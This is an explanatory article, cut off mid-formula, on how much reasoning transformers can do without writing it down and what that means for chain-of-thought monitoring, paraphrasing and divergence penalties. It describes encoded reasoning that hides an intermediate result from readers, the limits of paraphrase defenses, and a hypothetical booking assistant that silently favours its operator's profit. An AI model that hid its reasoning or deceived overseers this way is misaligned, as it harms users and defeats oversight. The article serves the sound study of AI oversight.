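# When language models need written reasoning, and what that means for paraphrasing and divergence penalties

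## Chain of thought, paraphrasing and divergence penalties: the basics

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given a question, it can answer immediately or first write out intermediate steps, called its chain of thought (CoT). Developers train current "reasoning models" to write long chains of thought because doing so improves accuracy on mathematics, coding and logic problems. The chain of thought also helps with oversight, because a person or a second program can check it for mistakes, cheating or harmful intent.

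Reading a model's chain of thought (CoT) is useful only as far as the text carries the reasoning. Two families of methods try to keep the reasoning in the text. In paraphrasing, another model rewords the CoT. A divergence penalty lowers the model's score during training for moving away from some reference text or model. Both methods work on words, but a language model does most of its computing in long lists of numbers that never become words. How much it can do with those numbers alone depends on its architecture, which for nearly all leading models is the transformer.

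### Inside a forward pass

A transformer handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. Attention lets each position in the text draw on information from earlier positions, and a small neural network, the MLP, then processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. One run through the layers is called a forward pass. The software then picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and starts the next pass.

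The vector that runs upward at each position is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel. Every layer reads from the stream and adds its output to it, so after any layer the stream is the original token vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far. Information stays in the stream until a later layer cancels it. The stream therefore serves as working memory within one pass, and nothing in it has to correspond to a word.

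Attention uses two vectors computed from the stream at each earlier position, rather than the stream itself. The key helps determine how much weight a later position gives to the earlier one, and the value is the content that passes across. Software stores these vectors in the key–value cache, or KV cache, to avoid recomputing them for every new token. *InfoFlow KV* (2026) describes how the model processes the whole prompt in a single forward pass, which fills the cache, and then adds one entry for each token it generates.

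Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* that the key-value cache adds no information to the residual stream. Keys and values are fixed functions of the residual stream, so a program can discard them and recompute them. When the team generated 30 tokens with the cache and 30 without it, always taking the most probable token, the outputs matched exactly in all six models. In Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model with 34 layers, the cache takes 136 KB per token and a single residual vector takes 5 KB. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) make a stronger claim in *State over Tokens*. They argue that only the tokens persist from one pass to the next, because the model could rebuild everything else from them.

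That is correct, but the tokens determine the activations (the numbers inside the layers) only together with the model's weights. A person reading the tokens does not see what layer 20 computed from them, but later positions can use that result, whether the software stored it or recomputed it.

### The token bottleneck

The restriction that makes written reasoning matter lies in the direction in which information can travel. With the equations of Qasim and colleagues reduced to their dependencies, the residual stream at layer ℓ + 1 and position p is

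stream(ℓ + 1, p) = F( stream(ℓ, 1), stream(ℓ, 2), …, stream(ℓ, p) ),

where F stands for the attention and MLP computations of that layer. Everything on the right-hand side comes from one layer down, at this position or an earlier one. Information therefore moves up through the layers and forward through the text, and never back down.

Suppose layer 20 of a 34-layer model has just produced a partial result at position 50. Layers 21 to 34 can use it at that position and every later one, but layer 5 at position 51 cannot, because nothing it can read contains the result. If the rest of the problem needs more sequential work than 14 layers can do, the model has to write something down. The token it writes goes into the first layer on the next pass, so all 34 layers can work on it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from several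 AI companies and institutes, describes the CoT as the only route from later layers to earlier ones.

The route is also narrow. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) specifies a test model with a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens and a residual stream of 2,048 numbers. Choosing one token conveys at most about 17 bits. The residual stream vector, at 16 bits per number, takes up 32,768 bits, roughly 1,900 times as much. These figures are upper limits on storage and don't measure how much of the vector is useful, but they give an idea of how much a model has to leave out when it writes a word.

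Parallel work has no comparable limit. Each layer processes all positions of a prompt at the same time, so a longer text allows more computation without adding layers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe the result as vast parallel computation combined with limited serial computation (steps that must wait for one another). A model may be able to do a thousand independent pieces of a task in one pass, but not a thousand steps that each need the result of the one before. Complexity theorists describe this boundary using classes of circuits, and the same three researchers have put upper bounds on the depth available in real models.

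All of this holds for the standard transformer. Some experimental designs feed the model's final vector back into the bottom layer in place of a token, so information can return to the lower layers without becoming text. Schulz (2025), in *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, discusses two designs that add loops of this general kind and notes that neither had yet scaled to the performance of the best models.

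### One sum, done two ways

A museum charges $14 for adults and $9 for children. Three adults and four children pay with a $100 note. How much change do they get?

A model that writes its steps might produce "3 × 14 = 42, 4 × 9 = 36, 42 + 36 = 78, 100 − 78 = 22". Each intermediate number becomes text, so the next forward pass can use it from the first layer.

A model that must answer at once has to produce "22" as its next token. The two multiplications do not depend on each other, so the lower layers could do both in parallel. The addition needs both products, and the subtraction needs the sum. The four operations therefore take three sequential rounds, which a model with several dozen layers may well have room for. A bill with several hundred items, in which each price depends on the running total so far, would probably need more rounds than the layers have room for. Researchers call the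 share of problems a model gets right when it must answer at once its no-CoT accuracy.

A model can also write out some steps and not others. It might write only "78" and then "22", having done three operations before writing the first number. Levy and colleagues illustrate this with the Catalan numbers (1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, …), where each entry depends on all the earlier ones. A program can compute two entries per round and print only the second. The printed entries are enough to continue the calculation but are not a full record of it.

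An overseer will find it harder to deal with a model that could have answered "22" immediately but writes out all four lines anyway, because its text may be identical to that of a model that needed every line.

### Needing to write and tending to write

Korbak and colleagues base their case for reading CoTs on this difference. A model cannot complete some tasks without externalizing its reasoning, which they call the necessity to think out loud. On other tasks, it could do without written reasoning but usually produces it anyway, which they call a propensity. The necessity comes from the architecture, while the propensity comes from training, and further training could remove it, for instance by rewarding shorter CoTs. In the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak called the claim about necessity more theoretical and the claim about propensity more empirical. As evidence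 for the propensity, he said that models often fail to keep information out of their CoT even when instructed to do so.

Whether a CoT is necessary depends on the model and the task. A small model might need written steps to do the museum sum when a large one doesn't. Korbak and colleagues expect fewer tasks to require written reasoning as models learn to do more complex reasoning in their activations. They also concede that nobody knows how much of CoT monitoring's success so far depends on models needing to write out their reasoning, rather than just tending to.

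Their central claim, the "externalized reasoning property", has two parts that need separate support. The first is that transformers must use the CoT as working memory on sufficiently difficult tasks, which follows from the bottleneck. The second is that humans can, by default, understand what the model writes there. The architecture doesn't guarantee this second part, and the argument for it is that models learn from human text and so tend to use words roughly as people do.

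Even where both parts hold, the property covers only some of the reasoning. Suppose a booking assistant has to work out a complicated group fare, far too long to do in one pass, and at one point picks the pricier of two suitable tickets because its operator earns more on it. The fare calculation has to appear in the text, but the preference doesn't, because it takes only a single comparison. An overseer who establishes that the CoT was necessary for the answer has therefore not established that it was necessary for the choice of ticket, which is why the customer paid more and what the overseer wanted to understand. Korbak and colleagues warn that a CoT on a hard task might contain only harmless-looking reasoning while the incriminating part stays hidden.

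### Paraphrasing

The threat behind the paraphrase defense is encoded reasoning: text that carries useful information for the model beyond what a reader would take it to mean. Levy and colleagues give a simple picture of it, a program that adds ten to every number it prints and subtracts ten from every number it reads. Its calculations come out right and its printout misleads everyone else. Roger and Greenblatt (2023), in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, built a working example with GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model. The model had to guess a user's politics from a remark about a president the user had liked or disliked, and then give an opinion to match. To do this reliably it needed an intermediate result, the year of the election. Roger and Greenblatt trained it to open its reply with one of 18 stock sentences, each standing for a different year. The model then matched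 users' views more often than a version trained to answer directly, with no visible reasoning about politics. A version that opened with a random sentence from the same list showed no gain, so the improvement came from the code. (In two of six training runs the model failed to learn to use it accurately.)

As a defense, a second model rewords the text while keeping its meaning, and the first model continues only from the reworded version. If the second model replaces the stock sentence for 1972 with some other polite opening, the year is lost. Roger and Greenblatt require a paraphraser too weak to notice the code and preserve it, but competent enough to maintain the quality of the text. With such a paraphraser, the coding schemes they tested could carry no more than about 3 bits per kilobyte of text. Developers can also paraphrase during training. Schulz argues that a model whose language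 drifts beyond what the paraphraser can follow will then lose content and score worse, which should discourage such drift. He adds that a model under enough training pressure might learn codes that survive the rewording.

Roger and Greenblatt state that their method measures how well hidden information can be removed from text, and that it does not make the text a more faithful account of the model's reasoning.

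### Divergence penalties

A divergence penalty addresses drift. Reasoning models learn largely by reinforcement learning, in which a correct final answer earns a reward however the model reached it. Nothing in that reward favors readable English, and Korbak and colleagues cite earlier research in which language models trained on outcomes moved away from it. Developers therefore often add a cost that grows as the model departs from a reference, usually a copy of itself from before this stage of training. The standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. In the token-level form given in *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (2026), it is a sum over the tokens the model has written:

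penalty = Σ log [ probability under the trained model / probability under the reference model ],

with each probability conditional on the text so far. A token to which the trained model gives a probability of 0.6 and the reference 0.3 adds log 2, about 0.69. A token to which both give the same probability adds nothing. Other versions use a different reference, such as the answer the same model gives after a paraphraser has reworded its CoT.

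Schulz expects a KL penalty to restrain dramatic changes of language. He thinks it might also unintentionally make hidden codes more likely, because a model can shift the meaning of conventional wording without increasing the penalty. The penalty is calculated from token probabilities, not activations, so two models that assign the same probabilities incur the same penalty, however different their internal computations. Training with the penalty does change the weights, and through them the activations, but it doesn't favor one hidden computation over another when both produce the same probabilities.

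The booking assistant's preference for the pricier ticket never appeared in the text, either openly or in coded form. How much we can learn about such unwritten computation from a method that acts only on text depends on how much a transformer can compute before it has to write. The clearest evidence on that comes from problems whose steps must be done in order.

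## Composing permutations: a problem that needs serial steps

Put five objects in a row, A B C D E, and rearrange them by following a list of instructions. Each instruction is a permutation, written here as five numbers. The instruction (2, 3, 1, 4, 5) moves whatever stands second into first place, whatever stands third into second place and whatever stands first into third place, and leaves the other two alone. Four instructions in a row give this:

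| Instruction | Row afterwards |
|---|---|
| start | A B C D E |
| (2, 3, 1, 4, 5) | B C A D E |
| (1, 2, 5, 3, 4) | B C E A D |
| (5, 1, 2, 3, 4) | D B C E A |
| (2, 1, 3, 5, 4) | B D C A E |

Each line depends on the line above it, and the order matters. Swapping the first two instructions would make the row after two steps B E A C D instead of B C E A D. A model that writes out the table has one easy step per line, while one that must name the last row immediately has to apply every instruction in a single forward pass.

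Five objects have 120 permutations. These permutations, together with the rule for combining them, form the group S5. The word problem of S5 is the task of finding the overall effect of a list of these permutations. This problem is useful for studying transformers because the lists can have any length, each step is trivial, and complexity theorists had classified it decades before the first transformer.

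### Circuits of fixed depth

Theorists study what a forward pass can do by modeling it as a Boolean circuit, a network of gates without loops in which each gate takes in ones and zeros and outputs a single one or zero. A circuit's size is its number of gates. Its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output, which is the number of steps that must happen one after another. Each circuit handles inputs of only one length, so theorists consider a family of circuits, one for each input length n, and study how size and depth grow with n. The three classes that matter here all limit size to polynomial growth, meaning no faster than some fixed power of n.

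AC0 is the class of problems that constant-depth circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can solve, where AND and OR gates may take any number of inputs. Such circuits can add two long binary numbers but cannot determine parity, whether the number of ones in the input is odd or even.

TC0 allows one more kind of gate, the majority gate, which outputs a one if more than half of its inputs are ones. With majority gates, a constant-depth circuit can count, which lets it compute parity, multiply, divide and sort.

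In NC1 circuits, AND and OR gates are limited to two inputs, but the depth can grow with the logarithm of n, so doubling the input length adds only a constant number of levels. These circuits can solve the word problem of S5 and of every other finite group.

A transformer without a CoT stays inside TC0 because its number of layers does not depend on the length of the text. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) outline the proof in their survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*. Each part of a layer can be computed by a small circuit of constant depth. Attention is the most demanding part because it averages values over n positions, which takes majority gates. A model with L layers stacks L sets of these circuits, so a longer prompt increases the total circuit's width but not its depth.

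The proof assumes that the model stores each number with about log n bits of precision, so that it can count to n. Real models use a fixed number of bits. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, proved that such a model, without a CoT, can solve only problems in AC0. They give the example of Meta's Llama 2, whose 16-bit format has no number between 256 and 258. The model therefore cannot spread its attention evenly over 257 tokens, although it reads up to 4,096. At the lengths they tested, however, 16-bit models could count well enough to add numbers, and they regard these models as closer to the log n case.

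### One gate for each written token

The main theorem of Li and colleagues describes what a CoT adds. For any polynomial T,

problems solvable by circuits with T(n) gates ⊆ problems solvable by a constant-depth transformer with T(n) steps of CoT,

where both counts hold up to a constant factor. The transformer needs only a fixed number of bits per stored number, and the length of its vectors has to grow no faster than log n.

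The proof uses one written token per gate. For example, a circuit with inputs x and y might first compute NOT x and then y AND (NOT x). If x = 0 and y = 1, the model writes "1" for the first gate and "1" for the second. The vector that marks each position also contains the type of the next gate and the positions of its inputs. Attention fetches the input values, the MLP applies the gate, and the model writes the result. Each written token enters the next pass at the bottom layer, so the model can compute as many gates as the circuit has.

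This result shows that such a model exists, but not that training would find it. The construction stores the circuit in the position vectors and allows a different model for each input length.

For permutations, a fixed number of gates can update the row by one instruction, so a CoT whose length is proportional to the list's is enough. The claim that a model without a CoT cannot do it relies on David Barrington's 1986 theorem that constant-depth circuits can translate every problem in NC1 into a question about a list of permutations of five objects. If a fixed-depth transformer could handle lists of any length without a CoT, TC0 and NC1 would be the same class.

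Most complexity theorists believe that the two classes differ, but nobody has proved it. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that nobody has even ruled out TC0 = P, where P is the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. The impossibility result for models with log n bits therefore depends on an unproven conjecture. The result for models with a fixed number of bits does not, because S5 composition provably lies outside AC0. The theorem about what a CoT adds doesn't depend on a conjecture either.

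A result of this kind rules out only models that are right on every input. A model could in principle fail on a tiny share of lists and still be accurate in practice. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) address this possibility for A5, the 60 permutations of five objects that an even number of swaps can produce. Assuming a slightly stronger version of the conjecture that TC0 and NC1 differ, they prove that on long random lists no constant-depth circuit of polynomial size beats guessing by more than a negligible margin. Their proof uses the fact that one can make any list look random by inserting random permutations and their inverses between neighboring elements, then undo the change at the end. If a circuit did slightly better than chance on random lists, one could run it on many randomized copies of a hard list and combine the results into the right answer. The circuit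 would then solve every list, which contradicts the assumption.

### Small transformers trained on the task

Li and colleagues trained small transformers of various depths from scratch for a million steps, with 64 fresh problems per step. One group of models learned to give only the answer, and another learned to write the intermediate results first. A third group also gave only the answer, but received the intermediate results as extra training targets. This third setting, called "hint", tests whether a CoT helps merely because it provides more information during training.

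On permutations of five objects, models without a CoT were usually about 20% accurate, the same as guessing a number from one to five. Only models with a CoT solved the task well. The researchers also tested iterated squaring, in which a model repeatedly squares a number and keeps the remainder after division by p. A single layer was enough with a CoT, while models without one did poorly. The last hard task was the circuit value problem, which means computing the output of a given circuit on given inputs. Models with a CoT always did better than both other groups, by the widest margin when the models were shallow. For comparison, the researchers tested addition with remainders, which is in TC0. Shallow models without a CoT did this well at moderate lengths.

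To save computing time, Li and colleagues scored the CoT models on whether they predicted every token of a correct chain from the tokens before it, rather than having them write the chain themselves.

The most detailed measurements of depth come from He and colleagues. They used A5 and trained the models without a CoT to output the running product at every position, so a lack of training signal could not explain a failure.

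| Layers | Accuracy without a CoT | Elements the model could track |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | collapses at a list length of 16 | about 8 |
| 4 | collapses at a list length of 64 | about 30 |
| 8 | still 89% at a list length of 64 | about 110 |

Models that wrote down the running product were right every time on lists of up to 128 elements, the longest tested. When the researchers replaced the finished chain of reasoning with filler, random tokens or a template, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about what guessing would give (1.7%). It fell to the same level in models that had been trained further with reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer.

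Written content is therefore necessary for this task, but it need not be readable, as He and colleagues stress. A model could use an arbitrary word for each of the 60 possible states and calculate just as well.

Their theory also implies a limit on automated checkers. A checker that reads the chain in a single pass can verify it if every step follows directly from the steps before it, because it can check all the steps in parallel. If the chain skips a stretch of serial steps, the checker would have to redo them with no more depth than the original model had.

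### How much a model has to write

A chain whose length in tokens is proportional to log n is too short to compose permutations. Li and colleagues explain that such a chain has only polynomially many possible versions, so a wide circuit can check them all in parallel and keep the consistent one. The chain therefore doesn't let a transformer solve any problem outside TC0. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) proved that a linear number of steps is enough for every regular language, including permutation composition. A regular language is a problem that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can solve while reading the input once. With a polynomial number of steps, a transformer can solve exactly the problems in P.

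Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, proved the matching lower bound without relying on any conjecture, for an idealized transformer in which each attention head attends to a single position. Such a transformer needs no CoT to recognize a regular language in AC0, but for any other regular language its CoT must grow in proportion to the input. S5 composition is outside AC0, so it needs a CoT of linear length.

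The proof shows that fixing a modest share of the input can make all the attention heads attend to that share. If the chain of thought is too short, the model's answer then no longer depends on the rest of the input. Such a model cannot compute parity, because flipping any one of the remaining bits changes the correct answer.

A chain that grows in proportion to the input can still skip some steps. Amiri and colleagues trained models on parity with only every k-th intermediate result written out, and the models succeeded as long as k was no more than about three. When they tried the same with A5, every shortened chain failed completely. Training probably did not find the solution when the intermediate targets were missing. Their four-layer models could track about 30 elements with no chain at all, which suggests that depth was not the problem.

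Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning about Reasoning*, derive lower bounds from a different bottleneck. In their abstract model of a transformer, only a fixed number of bits and a fixed number of attended tokens can cross from one part of the text to the other while the model produces a token. They prove that three problems then need a number of tokens at least proportional to the input:

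- deciding whether a string contains more ones than zeros
- finding two numbers in a list that, added to the last one, give a multiple of m
- deciding whether a path connects two points in a network

In pointer chasing, each entry in a list gives the position of the next entry to visit. A model needs only one token per jump, however long the list is.

These idealizations differ on which tasks need long reasoning chains. Parity needs a chain that grows linearly with the input when each attention head sees one position, but it is easy in Tomlinson and colleagues' model. Comparing the number of ones and zeros needs a linear chain in their model, even though it takes only a single majority gate, the gate that defines TC0.

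Their experiments favor the limit on information flow in this last case. With reasoning switched off, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 dropped to chance on all three problems as inputs grew toward 101 items. With reasoning on, it was almost always right, and its token use rose roughly in proportion to the input. A model can therefore need written steps even for a task with negligible serial depth. It may also write far more than it needs, since GPT-5.2 still solved the number-matching and path problems almost perfectly at the largest size when limited to 200 words.

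### Ten rounds for 1,024 permutations

The theorems about depth are about lists that grow without limit while the model stays the same. They don't rule out a solution at any particular length, because, as He and colleagues point out, a large enough circuit can be a table of all the answers for that length.

Permutations also allow a shortcut that needs much less computation. In this section's opening example, the first two instructions have the same effect as the single instruction (2, 3, 5, 1, 4), and the last two have the same effect as (1, 5, 2, 4, 3). A model can work out both in parallel and combine them into (2, 4, 3, 1, 5), which turns A B C D E into B D C A E, as before. Four instructions take two rounds this way, 1,024 take ten and a million take twenty. The method suits a transformer because each position can combine its own block of instructions with the block to its left, and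 information only has to move up through the layers and forward to later positions.

If each round took one layer, the 34 layers of Gemma 3 4B could compose 2³⁴ permutations, about 17 billion, which is more than any prompt can hold. The small models of He and colleagues roughly matched this doubling. Two layers tracked about 8 elements, four tracked 30, and eight tracked 110, while one doubling per layer would give 4, 16, and 256. All did far better than one element per layer. An overseer therefore can't conclude from the S5 theorem that a deep model must write something down to compose a few hundred permutations.

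Iterated squaring has no such general shortcut, as far as anyone knows. Starting from 5, repeatedly squaring and taking the remainder after division by 101 gives 25, 19, 58 and 31. Merging two squarings into one operation, "raise to the fourth power", doesn't help, because that operation still takes two multiplications in sequence. Cryptographers rely on the conjecture that n squarings take close to n sequential steps even with a polynomial number of processors.

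The conjecture holds only under certain conditions, such as the divisor being the product of two large primes. With 101, which is prime, the remainders return to 5 after 20 squarings, so a thousand squarings, or 50 full cycles, must also give 5, and there is no need to carry them out. More generally, anyone who knows the divisor's prime factors can shorten the calculation. Li and colleagues used primes below 1,000 and acknowledge that their setup does not quite meet the conditions. Their result on squaring is evidence about what small models learn, but it does not test the conjecture.

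The claim that a fixed-depth model can't solve the circuit value problem at all lengths needs a weaker assumption than the same claim about composing permutations. Every problem in P reduces to the circuit value problem, so a fixed-depth model could solve it at all lengths only if TC0 = P. The claim about permutations assumes that TC0 differs from NC1, which would imply that TC0 also differs from P.

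Real models can also fall well short of what their depth allows. He et al. gave A5 problems in words to Alibaba's Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, describing the permutations as rotations of an object and listing the effect of each rotation in the prompt. With its full CoT, the largest model was right 62% of the time on four rotations. With no CoT, or with filler in its place, no model exceeded 3%. A shortage of layers can hardly explain this, because four rotations take just two rounds of pairwise combination, and the models did equally badly on a group in which order doesn't matter and counting is enough. It seems more likely that the models had never learned to do such lookups without writing them out, which further training might change.

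### Benchmark problems sorted by number of steps

In *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, Kurtulush (2026) looked for the same pattern in ordinary test questions. The study compared short direct answers with answers written after a CoT, using three models (Qwen-2.5 7B, Qwen-2.5 32B and Llama-3.1 8B) and five benchmarks. A CoT raised accuracy by 54 to 68 percentage points on two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH, but by at most 5 points on two multiple-choice benchmarks of general knowledge and science.

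Sorting the problems by number of steps gives the more interesting result. These are the figures for the largest model on GSM8K, a collection of school word problems:

| Calculation steps | Without CoT | With CoT | Problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.2% | 97.9% | 48 |
| 2–3 | 53.8% | 94.8% | 444 |
| 4–6 | 18.0% | 91.5% | 294 |
| 7 or more | 7.1% | 92.9% | 14 |

The gap between direct answers and CoT remained when Kurtulush changed the names and numbers in the problems, so memorized answers do not explain it. The design has several weaknesses, though, which limit what the gradient can tell us about serial depth:

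- The direct answers could run to 32 tokens on GSM8K and 64 on MATH. That is enough to write down an intermediate number or two, so the condition is not a single forward pass.
- Counting steps is not the same as measuring depth. The museum sum earlier has four operations but only three rounds, and problems with more steps also tend to be harder in other ways.
- The CoT condition allowed much more computation in total, and Kurtulush concedes that the design cannot separate this from the effect of writing intermediate results.
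- A second language model, asked to sort the questions into the study's theoretical categories, agreed with the original labels only weakly (a kappa of 0.29, where 1 is perfect agreement and the target was 0.7).
- On HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, the accuracies by depth for the largest model without a CoT average out at about 16%, while the study's overall figure for the same condition is 62.2%. The HumanEval gradient is best left out until someone explains the discrepancy.

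The theory behind the study comes from a theorem that Lijie Chen, Binghui Peng and Hongxun Wu proved in 2024. They showed, without relying on any unproven conjecture, that a transformer with L layers fails to compose L functions in sequence once the prompt is long enough. Kurtulush calculated that, for the smallest of the three models, the required length is a number with more than 10³⁴ digits, far longer than any prompt used in practice. The study is right to present the theorem as motivation and not as a prediction.

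The remaining evidence is plausible but indirect. These models get worse at answering directly as problems require more steps, and the drop comes at four to six steps in a model with 64 layers. He et al. found something similar on MATH-500, a selection of harder problems. When they replaced the CoT of four models of different sizes with filler, the models lost 52 to 60 points but still solved 13% to 33% of the problems, with the largest model solving the most. He et al. say the models solved these problems without any serial computation. That is an overstatement, because a forward pass through dozens of layers does a good deal of serial work, and the serial part of these problems fits into one pass.

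### Sorting tasks by what the theory implies

| Kind of task | Example | Does the theory require writing? |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup | Recalling a fact, or finding one entry in a list | No. A few layers are enough, whatever the length of the prompt. |
| Parallel search | Checking whether any two numbers in a list, added to the last one, give a multiple of m | Not for lack of depth, since the model can check all pairs at once. Limits on information flow may still require extra tokens, and whether these need any content is a separate question. |
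| Short chains | The museum sum, or four permutations | No. Whether a model can do without writing depends on its layers and its training, and theorems about growing inputs do not settle it. |
| Long chains with a shortcut | 1,024 permutations | Only beyond some length, if TC0 and NC1 differ. Pairwise combination takes 10 rounds here, which a deep model may have room for. |
| Long chains with no known shortcut | Iterated squaring with a divisor of unknown factors, or evaluating a deep circuit | Yes, once the chain needs more sequential steps than one pass provides. This rests on conjectures that most experts accept. |

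## Gemma 3: how long a computation fits between two written tokens

The number of sequential steps that fit into one forward pass depends on what counts as a step. Counting layers is convenient for rough estimates but imprecise. Normalization, which rescales a vector to a standard size, could count as its own layer or as part of the next one, and an attention layer does more sequential work than a single matrix multiplication. Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind count elementary operations instead. Their measure, opaque serial depth, is the length of the longest computation a model can do without passing through an interpretable intermediate step, such as a written token.

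### From gates to opaque serial depth

The measure builds on circuit depth, the longest path through a circuit, as in the theorems about TC0. Here, however, each wire carries a number with a fixed count of bits instead of a single one or zero, and a gate can do one of two things:

- combine two numbers by an associative operation, such as addition, multiplication, maximum or minimum
- apply a function to a single number, such as an exponential, provided that the function consists of smooth (strictly, analytic) pieces

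Each gate counts as one step and accepts only two numbers, so adding up a long list takes several steps. The circuit adds neighbors in pairs, then adds those sums in pairs, and so on, which takes log₂ n steps, rounded up, for n numbers. The shortcut for composing permutations works the same way.

Many different circuits can compute the same function, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues define a network's depth as the depth of the shallowest circuit that computes the same function and has size polynomial in the network's number of parameters. Without the size limit, a lookup table listing the answer to every possible input would qualify, and elaborate computations could look shallow.

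Opaque serial depth is measured on a model's whole run, treated as one large circuit with a copy of the network for each generated token. Each copy receives the prompt and the tokens that earlier copies produced. Some nodes in the circuit are marked as interpretable, in this case the input and output tokens. From each marked node, a search follows every path back toward the inputs, counting steps until it meets another marked node. The largest count is the opaque serial depth.

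In a standard transformer, any path traced back from a token reaches earlier tokens within one forward pass. A 50,000-token chain of thought therefore has no more opaque serial depth than its last forward pass, however much serial work the model does over the whole text.

### A small network with a depth of 9

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the count with a network that has one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights and adds the products. The hidden neurons then apply a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

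| Part of the network | Multiplying | Adding up | ReLU | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer (one input per neuron) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Second hidden layer (four inputs per neuron) | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Output (four inputs) | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

The total depth is 9 steps. The network does 24 multiplications, but those within a layer happen at the same time and count as one step. If both hidden layers had 1,024 neurons, the network would do more than a million multiplications, but each sum would take only 10 steps instead of 2, so the total depth would rise only to 25.

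### The bounds for Gemma 3

Brown-Cohen and colleagues did the same count by hand for Gemma 3, a family of models whose weights Google has published. T is the number of tokens in the context.

| Model | Layers | Bound on opaque serial depth | At the longest context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,370 + 8 log₂ T | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,036 + 10 log₂ T | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,482 + 16 log₂ T | 8,754 |
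| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,322 + 20 log₂ T | 11,662 |

For the largest model, a context of 131,072 tokens makes log₂ T exactly 17, so the bound is 11,322 + 20 × 17 = 11,662. (The researchers write the longest context as 128,000 tokens and round its logarithm, 16.97, up to 17.)

The formula follows from the structure of the model. In 52 of the 62 layers, attention covers only a window of recent tokens, and each of these layers takes 185 steps. In the other 10, attention covers the whole context. These layers take 165 + 2 log₂ T steps each, because attention sums over all T positions twice, first to normalize its weights and then to average the values. Reading in a token, the last normalization and scoring the vocabulary add 52 steps:

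52 × 185 + 10 × (165 + 2 log₂ T) + 52 = 11,322 + 20 log₂ T.

Doubling the context raises log₂ T by one and so adds 20 steps, less than 0.2% of the total. Going from 1,024 tokens to 131,072 adds 140 steps.

These steps are far smaller than the steps in a CoT. Of the 185 in a windowed layer, 140 are additions inside long sums. A layer might well need all 185 to combine two permutations, which a model with a CoT could do in one written line. So the count of 11,662 doesn't mean that Gemma 3 27B can carry out that many steps of an argument without writing any of them down. The ratio between two models' counts, made in the same way, is more informative than either count alone.

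### Why these are upper bounds

Finding the shallowest circuit that computes the same function as a given network is generally intractable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead measure the depth of one circuit that is known to work, the network's own sequence of operations. This gives an upper bound on the true depth, because a different circuit might compute the same function in fewer sequential steps.

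They also wrote a program that computes a bound from a model's code in seconds, while a careful count by hand can take hours. For Gemma 3 27B, the program gives 14,856, which is 27% above the manual figure, because it misses some ways to shorten the circuit. For instance, it may count adding a constant as a separate step when the constant could be included in the preceding sum.

They also used this program to examine a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many MLPs. The bound was 4,096, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B, and they conclude that this design probably reduces depth. Some of the difference is due to layer count, since the model they tested has 28 layers and Gemma 3 12B has 48. The bound per layer is still lower, at about 146 compared with 235.

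The bounds also depend only on the architecture, so they would be the same for a model with random weights. Training may leave most of the available depth unused, as it apparently did in the Qwen3 models that could not follow four rotations without a CoT.

An overseer can therefore conclude that the model has to write something down if a task needs more serial steps than the bound allows. The bound doesn't show whether the model can silently do a task that needs fewer steps. Even the first conclusion is hard to use, because nobody knows the minimum number of steps for realistic tasks, such as planning to deceive a monitor.

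### A rule for deciding which nodes count

The result depends heavily on which nodes are marked as interpretable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave that decision to the user of the measure, but suggest two ways to make it. The user can test whether an observer can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the node's content, or look at what training optimized the node for. By the second criterion, text the model learned to produce from human writing qualifies, though heavy training toward correct answers could weaken the case.

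Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, turned the second approach into a rule. Their work comes from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. They count a node as "natural-language-rooted" if it meets three conditions:

- **Natural-language initialization.** The model learned to produce the node's outputs by imitating material that people can understand. Code, images and audio qualify, and so does text written by other models, even if it is garbled.
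- **No expansion of the output space.** With minor exceptions such as end-of-text markers, the node can only output tokens that got their meaning from this early training.
- **No change in the type of data.** Developers have not altered the model to treat the tokens as something else, such as a coded copy of its activations.

They add, for clarity, that training must not send gradients back through the node. Training uses gradients to work out how to adjust each weight. Picking a token normally blocks them, so later passes cannot push the token toward a meaningless but useful value through many tiny adjustments.

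They call the longest path between such nodes NLS depth, for "natural-language-rooted node"-separated depth. They also changed the gates. A gate can compute any function of two 32-bit numbers, and a circuit can have up to 10²⁶ of them. This allows several savings. One wire can carry two 16-bit activations, one gate can do several operations in a row, and parts of the normalization can run alongside other work. For Gemma 3 1B, their count is

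22 × 73 + 4 × 79 + 32 = 1,954,

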